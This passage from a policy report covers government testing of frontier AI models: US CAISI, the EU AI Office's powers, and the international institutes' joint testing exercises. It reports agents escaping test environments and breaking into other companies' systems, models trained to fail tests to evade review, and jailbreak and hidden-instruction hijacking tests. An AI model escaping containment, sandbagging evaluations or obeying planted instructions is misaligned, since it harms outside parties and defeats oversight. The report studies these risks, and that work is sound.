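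CAISI and AISI later carried out a joint preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out cyberattacks. Because the finding covers attempts, whether or not they succeeded, it concerns Kimi's safeguards more than its skill. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the finding in an August letter to the Commerce Department.

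### Less money and fewer reports

In his letter, Khanna mainly objected to what CAISI had stopped publishing. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports around the time of a presidential order in June 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Citing press reports, Khanna added that the White House had abruptly removed two CAISI leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Fall, and that CAISI had taken down documentation about its agreements with developers. Fall had just become director when the May agreements came out, and in August CAISI had no permanent director.

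The objections came from both parties. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI resume publication, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that publishing served the administration's own aims, because CAISI had been pointing out weaknesses in Chinese models that American companies can hardly avoid without being told about them. The government has a fair case for withholding a working jailbreak or a nuclear test question, but it is much harder to see what it gains by withholding a comparison like the DeepSeek one, which contained neither.

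CAISI's small budget, only a fraction of AISI's, also limits it. Congress has not authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It therefore rests on executive decisions that a later secretary can reverse. Lutnick, as secretary, has already renamed and redirected it.

### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a second route to early access, in which CAISI has no obvious leading role. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that Trump told the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily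 give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, under rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks.

As described, the designation depends on a model's hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at cyberattacks might never qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with developers.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the order as largely an expansion of what companies already did to a broader range of agencies. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that some officials believe the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. These views may both be right, since a developer that already sent its models to CAISI would notice little change, while inside the government the decision about which models matter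 moved from a measurement agency to an intelligence agency.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House showed the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). It was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked, among other things, whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain because the White House asked in September for new models to be kept from AISI until American testers had finished.

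Some of this secrecy is useful because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, or to fail if it wanted to avoid review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* sensibly suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether the review applies to them. Small companies that were not at the August meeting need a published threshold more than OpenAI does.

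The White House also excluded open-weight models from the framework's voluntary testing, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), and Cairncross wants American ones to spread around the world. Early testing would help most with these models because nobody can recall published weights. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after launch, the company can add a filter or switch the model off. The government can test open-weight models after release without asking the developer, as it did with DeepSeek, but by then it can only warn people about what it finds.

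### How voluntary is it?

Trump's order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance, so a developer that refuses to give the government early access breaks no law. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he could not lawfully have imposed either requirement unless an existing or new statute authorized it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

A developer that refuses to take part in the voluntary framework may still face consequences. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. The administration then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved, PYMNTS reports. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approval. The Center for American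 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the framework as voluntary in name only. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) put it more mildly, saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

"Licensing" may be too generous a word for this system, because a licence applicant can usually read the conditions and appeal a refusal. Here the threshold is secret, officials rely on whatever penalties they can find in other laws, and a company that complies has no assurance that they will leave its model alone. Anthropic let the US government test Fable's safeguards before launch and still lost the model. The pressure probably does produce access, though. If the aim is only to have American testers examine new American models, the system may work rather well until a company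 challenges it in court.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The companies choose the auditors, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

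An auditor of this kind mainly checks whether a company follows its own rules. These checks are useful, because METR's work inside four companies showed how much depends on monitoring and staff practice, but they do not replace testing what the model can do. The accord also has no public board to oversee the auditors. In this it resembles American financial auditing before the Enron scandal of 2001, when accountants largely supervised themselves. Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but a public board now inspects the auditors' work and can punish them.

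Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force five days later and presented it as a sequel to the accord. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for (The Business Times, *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The group is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

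Before he started, Clayton rejected a pause in AI development and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Liability law may make a company more careful, but it works mostly after someone has been hurt, and it does not give government testers the right to see a model before launch. Clayton also pointed to his time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he promoted investment and protected investors together. That commission oversees the board that inspects auditors, so he is familiar with the kind of independent inspection the accord lacks, but it is unclear whether he will recommend it.

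### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would replace this mixture of agreements and pressure with law. Three of them differ widely on who would examine the models.

| Bill | Who examines | What the developer must provide | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Code, training data and weights, on request | No release without compliance; daily fines |
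| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Independent organisations with a government licence | Risk plans, incident reports and access for reviewers | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | NSA | The model, with details of training, safety tests and release plans | Release generally waits until the developer has carried out the NSA's recommendations |

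Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote the Energy Department bill. It would apply to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. A developer can check that number itself, which it cannot do with the NSA's classified benchmark. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, and the department could change it only if Congress agreed. The bill would also let officials collect weights from every leading company, and a government that did so would have to guard a very attractive target.

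Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler chose the NSA to test models. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He has a point about clearances, for the reasons that led to TRAINS. However, the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it could use a model that is good at hacking, and it may prefer not to disclose some of the flaws such a model finds. Under the bill, the NSA would get 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This is useful because officials could not block a model merely by being slow, but an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

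Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that licensed reviewers would assess companies' practices and their response to risks under the Act. This would roughly provide the public authority that the accord's auditors lack, one that can decide who is fit to do the work. In June the same two members had published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. That is about ten times the lowest estimate of its present budget, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Under the draft, CAISI would evaluate models and write voluntary standards, so being written into law would not by itself give it the right to demand a model.

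Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into smaller bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached a full House vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

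Any bill that has not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a testing law in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would usually need four Republicans to bring it to a vote. Trump has resisted new regulation, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans, including Hawley, Lawler and Obernolte, want some kind of compulsory review, but they have not yet agreed on who should carry it out.

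## The European Union: evaluation under legal powers

Britain and the United States depend on developers' consent to test frontier models. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. By early December the office had sent developers many questions but had apparently not ordered an evaluation. An EU agency started testing two of the most capable American models in September, but it negotiated access to them.

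The Act's strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. The threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. This is a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's American bill.

### From a warning to a fine

The process can start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" about a model's risks. The office does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one. Being able to act without an alert mattered in August 2026 because the panel had only just held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

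The AI Office would normally ask for documents next, though it can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission may request the technical records that the Act already requires developers to keep, along with anything else it needs to check compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024).

The office can test a model on two grounds, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether a developer is obeying the Act, but only after finding the documents insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk without meeting that condition, which is quicker when a model looks dangerous. In both cases the office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but it does not need the Board's agreement. Its request for access must state the reasons,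 the deadline and the fines for refusing.

If the office finds a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to tell a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of pursuing the case.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Article 101 applies the same 3% ceiling to refusing to provide documents or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for those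 refusals.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

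### What developers have to open up

The Act itself is vague about how deep the testers' access goes. Article 92 mentions only APIs, the interfaces through which programs send a model questions, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission filled this in with its July regulation, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission may now ask for:

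- the access that the developer's own employees have, at every level
- the model's weights
- the computers that host the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it

On paper, the Commission's powers allow white-box access to a model. But the Commission can request only what suits the aims of the evaluation, so it probably could not demand the weights for a test that needs only the model's outputs.

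The regulation does not mention safeguards-off access by name, but it forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Refusals and filters impede evaluations that aim to measure dangerous capabilities. If the developer's staff use a version without safeguards, the Commission has a good argument for getting it too. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer cannot comply formally while making the model too slow for the thousands of runs that a serious test may need.

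The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This addresses governments' fear that the developer will see their test questions. But the logs can also reveal a stolen password or an agent that has started attacking outsiders, as agents did in AISI's July test. If logging is off, the Commission has to watch for these problems itself. The regulation allows logging to be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so basic security alarms could stay on.

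### Choosing and vetting the testers

The Commission can test models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can pick experts directly from the scientific panel, choose them from a standing list it draws up after a public call, or hire a contractor under its ordinary purchasing rules.

To judge independence, the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had contracts in at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with other developers also count. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The developer can object to an expert and give reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment.

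The Commission must take these ties "into account", which is weaker than a ban. It probably had little choice, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models got it by working with the companies that make them, often for pay. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin. The Commission may have almost nobody to appoint if it applies the test strictly, but applying it loosely could allow a developer's regular contractor to examine that developer on the public's behalf.

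The security rules are also fairly loose. The Commission has to check that an expert has information security protocols, and the expert must maintain them, but the regulation names no standard and does not require a security clearance. That may be adequate for an expert who sends questions through an API, but it seems too weak for one who handles the weights of a model that can break into company networks.

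In November 2026 the consulting firm Capgemini announced that it would lead a consortium working for the AI Office. The other members are the consultancy Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. According to ITPro, the consortium will build tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and do technical assessments when the AI Office requests them.

### Who may be told

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. They must protect source code and other trade secrets, keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information to what they must protect.

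A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised Article 78 for not distinguishing publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator. A company's good reasons for keeping its source code from the public may not apply to officials sworn to secrecy. This criticism is now much weaker for frontier models, because the July regulation explicitly gives officials access to source code and weights under a duty of confidentiality.

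Information can move fairly freely inside the EU, because the confidentiality duties do not stop the Commission and the member states' authorities from exchanging information or sending warnings, including across borders. The article that sets out these duties, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a security clearance only for documents about certain AI systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities provide themselves, so it does not require one for reading the results of a frontier model test. The Commission could impose that requirement only by classifying the results under its separate security rules.

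Sharing with governments outside the EU is harder. Paragraph 5 of *Article 78*, as it stood in April 2026, allows the Commission and member states to pass on confidential information if four conditions hold:

- the exchange is necessary
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements
- the recipient is one of the "regulatory authorities of third countries"
- the EU or the member state has a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection

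The third condition could exclude the bodies that would find the information most useful. AISI and CAISI test models, but neither is a regulator. Read literally, the paragraph would let the Commission send a confidential finding to a British regulator with no expertise in frontier models, but not to AISI. A court might read the phrase more broadly to include any public body with an official role in overseeing AI. Until someone settles the point, a cautious official has a reason not to share confidential findings. The Commission can still discuss test methods and other material that is not confidential, and a developer could presumably agree to have its own secrets shared with AISI.

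Even with a confidentiality arrangement, the Commission would not have to share anything, because under the paragraph it "may" do so. The paragraph also does not cover a warning too urgent to wait for such an arrangement, unless officials can first remove everything confidential from it.

An ally that sends information to the Commission may also worry that the developer's representatives will see it. If the Commission opens proceedings against a developer, the developer has a right to see the evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, without redactions, under a promise of secrecy. Anyone who voluntarily supplied a document for the proceedings is taken to have accepted this. The Commission's regulation exempts confidential information supplied by "other competent authorities", which may or may not include a foreign testing institute. The Commission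 may still disclose exempt information if it needs it to prove an infringement. This is fair to the accused company, but an intelligence service would want to know for certain whether a sensitive finding would be protected before handing it over.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission can only evaluate a few models itself, so it relies on developers to bring in their own testers. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and try to break their safeguards. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, details how developers can show they have done so.

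Companies that follow the Code's safety and security chapter test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it before release. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the Code's process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company gives some evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, and promises not to retaliate against those who test in good faith.

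The second exception weakens the Code because qualified testers are scarce and the developer judges who is qualified. The AI Office can ask the developer to show how hard it looked for testers, but only afterwards.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta did not sign. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act, but the detailed commitment comes from the Code. Meta could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough, but it would have to convince the AI Office, which has said that companies that have not signed the Code can expect more requests for information.

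### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding.

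Developers were probably right to treat the requests as compulsory, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, which covers the models themselves, and it makes no exception for simple requests. The rule is different for AI systems built on top of models, where a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it sends a false or misleading answer. By 9 November the developers had answered, and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

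On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In those cases, a legal duty to report and fines for failing to answer do not help much.

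Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said that the Commission could go on to open investigations. That suggests it had not by then used its power to order evaluations under Article 92, the power that most clearly sets the EU apart from Britain. It had announced no evaluation by early December, but three or four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Commission could order a test without telling the public.

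The Commission did get access to restricted models another way, through ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In September ENISA began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first offered it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Negotiations over the type and extent of access had taken months, and the American restrictions on foreign users had delayed them further. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's launch.

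ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act. The Commission has not said that the AI Office has either model, and nothing indicates that it used Article 92 to get them for ENISA. The new powers may have influenced Anthropic, which handed over Mythos 5 within six weeks of their taking effect. But OpenAI had already offered the Commission a specialised cyber model in May, before officials could compel access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The difference between the two companies seems to result more from their own choices, and Washington's, than from the Act.

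### Where the legal power runs out

The Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer can avoid an evaluation by not offering the model in Europe, just as it could avoid a British testing law, so the Commission had no obvious legal claim to Mythos 5.1. Few companies would give up the European market to avoid a test of an ordinary commercial model. But a developer loses much less by staying out if it intends to give the model to only a few dozen partners, so the Act is weakest for the models that developers consider most dangerous.

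The AI Act also does little for pre-deployment testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows. The Commission can question a developer about its earlier tests once the model is on the market, but it cannot require access to run its own tests before then. AISI has often had access to models before release, although it has no legal powers.

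The same exclusion makes it unclear whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted November's questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. If the model is already on sale in Europe, the exclusion should not apply, even if the agents escaped during a later test. If the model is unreleased, the developer has a much stronger case for the exclusion. This gap is awkward because an agent's attack on a website can do the same harm whether or not the model was on sale.

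American law could also obstruct testing. If the US again barred foreigners from a model, as it did in June, and the Commission demanded access, the developer would have to disobey one of them. Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent violations, but a company obeying its own government could argue that it had no real choice. The Commission could then order the model off the European market, but the model would remain untested and the Commission would risk a wider dispute with the US. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

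Even when developers cooperate, the AI Office needs enough staff to test their models. It had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. Those two teams together are smaller than the technical staff of AISI, which does not enforce any laws. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, subject to the EU budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, would concentrate the existing staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible because a single thorough evaluation could occupy much of the safety team for weeks.

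The Commission also needs a secure place to test models. In September it said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The following month, attackers used a publicly available AI tool against the Commission's systems. Commission staff detected the attack on 22 October and took several applications offline, but the Commission confirmed it publicly only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The Commission had found no sign of a breach affecting its staff as a whole, and nobody has suggested that the attackers reached a test environment. But a developer that did not want to hand over its weights could now cite the attack as a reason.

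The July regulation allows the Commission to test models on the developer's computers, so it can avoid holding the weights. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, accepts that access is necessary but points out that developers would still define what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants them to disclose those choices in a common public format. This would help the AI Office compare companies and decide where to use its few testers, without requiring anyone to move a model.

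## The international network of government institutes: joint testing exercises

The AI Office, AISI and CAISI belong to an international network in which government testers compare methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Groups of members have tested models together in three exercises, mainly to learn why institutes that test the same model can get different results.

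The network has no power to demand a model from a developer. Each member has only the access it can get in its own jurisdiction, and only the Commission can use its powers under the AI Act. In their joint work, the institutes have mostly used models whose weights are public.

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name fits fairly well, because the network's exercises had been about measurement from the start.

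| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, San Francisco, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and multilingual ability | US, UK and Singapore |
| Second, Paris, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| Third, Vancouver, July 2025 | Two unnamed models in each half | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

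### One model, three scores

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and met weekly to compare results. They knew that two of their three tests were too easy for the model, but this did not matter much because they wanted to try out the process of testing together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

One of the easy tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it reason step by step. The largest gap in scores was between the American and Singaporean institutes, although their prompts were the most similar and used the same eight examples. Singapore first got 89.9% and the Americans got 96.4%.

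To find the cause, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. The differences came from the limit on answer length and from parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer last. If it reaches the length limit first, the program may find no answer, or take a number from the middle of the working, and mark the question wrong. A program set to look for "1200" might also reject "$1,200.00". Once the institutes had fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means the first set-up had lowered it by a net 63 correct answers in every 1,000. Britain's score of 94.8% was still slightly below the American one, and the gap was larger than the two stated margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) combined.

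On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British institute gave Llama basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean institute added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent more time refining its instructions, and it scored 82.7. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a careful user could get. If a government required extra precautions for any model that scored above 80, Llama would need them based on the American score but not the British one.

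The institutes dealt with this by reporting the range of scores across prompting methods. They also discussed registering their test designs in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. The Americans ran the third test, which measured ability in 14 languages, alone. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, all the worked examples were in English, which may have widened the gap.

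### The same answers, different graders

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes standardised much more than in the first exercise. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages with one open-source toolkit, then sent the models' answers and a grading guide to institutes with native speakers. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

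The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, though some languages had only part of it. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. They name both models but do not say which got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. But both models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

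A third AI model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu. In Japan's figures for 400 answers from one model, human graders rejected 81 answers and the AI grader rejected only 41, all of which the humans had also rejected. An institute would therefore report that 80% of the answers were acceptable if it used human graders, and 90% if it used the AI grader. Across the exercise, the two kinds of grader disagreed most often when a model gave a warning and then supplied the harmful information. The AI grader often accepted such answers because of the warning.

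Human graders sometimes disagreed with one another. One model gave similar answers in English and French to a prompt asking how a rogue agent had disabled copyright protection, but only the English grader thought the answer too vague to be of practical use. Another prompt was meant to test respect for the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which caused a problem for the Canadians who graded the Cantonese answers because that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A shared grading guide can reduce disagreements about whether an answer is too vague, but it cannot remove differences between countries' copyright laws.

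### Agents are harder to compare

The network published its third exercise to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). It is the largest so far. The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking tests used software that the US government's CAISI had written. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers two sets of tests.

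In the first set, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request that exposed the agent to hidden instructions, as in CAISI's hijacking tests, here to send money or private data to a stranger. Still others were innocent tasks that an agent could easily do carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

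On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. These rates are lower than those in the second exercise, but an agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools, as well as by doing harm. In English, the agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks because they could not use the tools. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate for all the tasks was extremely difficult to interpret, and that evaluators should report results for each kind of task separately.

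Canada's results in Farsi support that advice. The agents seemed to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed more often when they tried to use Farsi tools. The Canadian testers found that in many cases the agents had started the harmful task but could not finish it. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

AI graders had more trouble judging agents than chat answers. One grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The English baseline also varied. The Canadians reported a 57.1% English pass rate for the better agent and the French reported 60%, perhaps because they treated ungradable tasks differently.

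Britain led the second set of tests and ran it with the AI Office and Australia. Two open-weight models tried to solve hacking puzzles, 40 from a difficult collection called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called Intercode. The three institutes started from the same settings:

- 10 attempts at each puzzle
- a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt
- a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words)
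- tools for running commands and Python programs

They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles made by far the biggest difference. In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. New prompts had no significant effect, and neither did removing a tool, since the agents usually worked around it. A higher temperature made one model worse, but the report identifies it as Model E in the detailed analysis and Model F in the closing findings.

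The number of attempts matters because an agent can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail on another. This happened on about half of the Intercode puzzles (49% for one model and 57% for the other). An agent with a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt will have an average score of about 30%, but it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). The first figure is more useful to someone who wants to rely on the agent, and the second to someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying. Two institutes could run identical tests and one could publish 30% and the other 97%, so each has to state which figure it is giving.

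Faults in the test environment also affected the scores. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agents could not download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. An institute whose test machines had a working connection might well have got a higher score from the same model.

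Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to try out settings on a few tasks before a full test, and to check that every task is solvable. They also recommend setting the token limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping. For these two models that point came before 1 million tokens, and raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost nothing. But in AISI's later network attack test, newer models were still improving at 100 million. A fixed limit agreed in 2025 would have made those models look much weaker than they were, so it makes more sense to standardise how evaluators find the limit.

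In June 2026, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) published a joint follow-up on agents that expose sensitive data during routine use, without an attacker. AISI does not mention a fourth network-wide exercise in its accounts of the network's 2026 work.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

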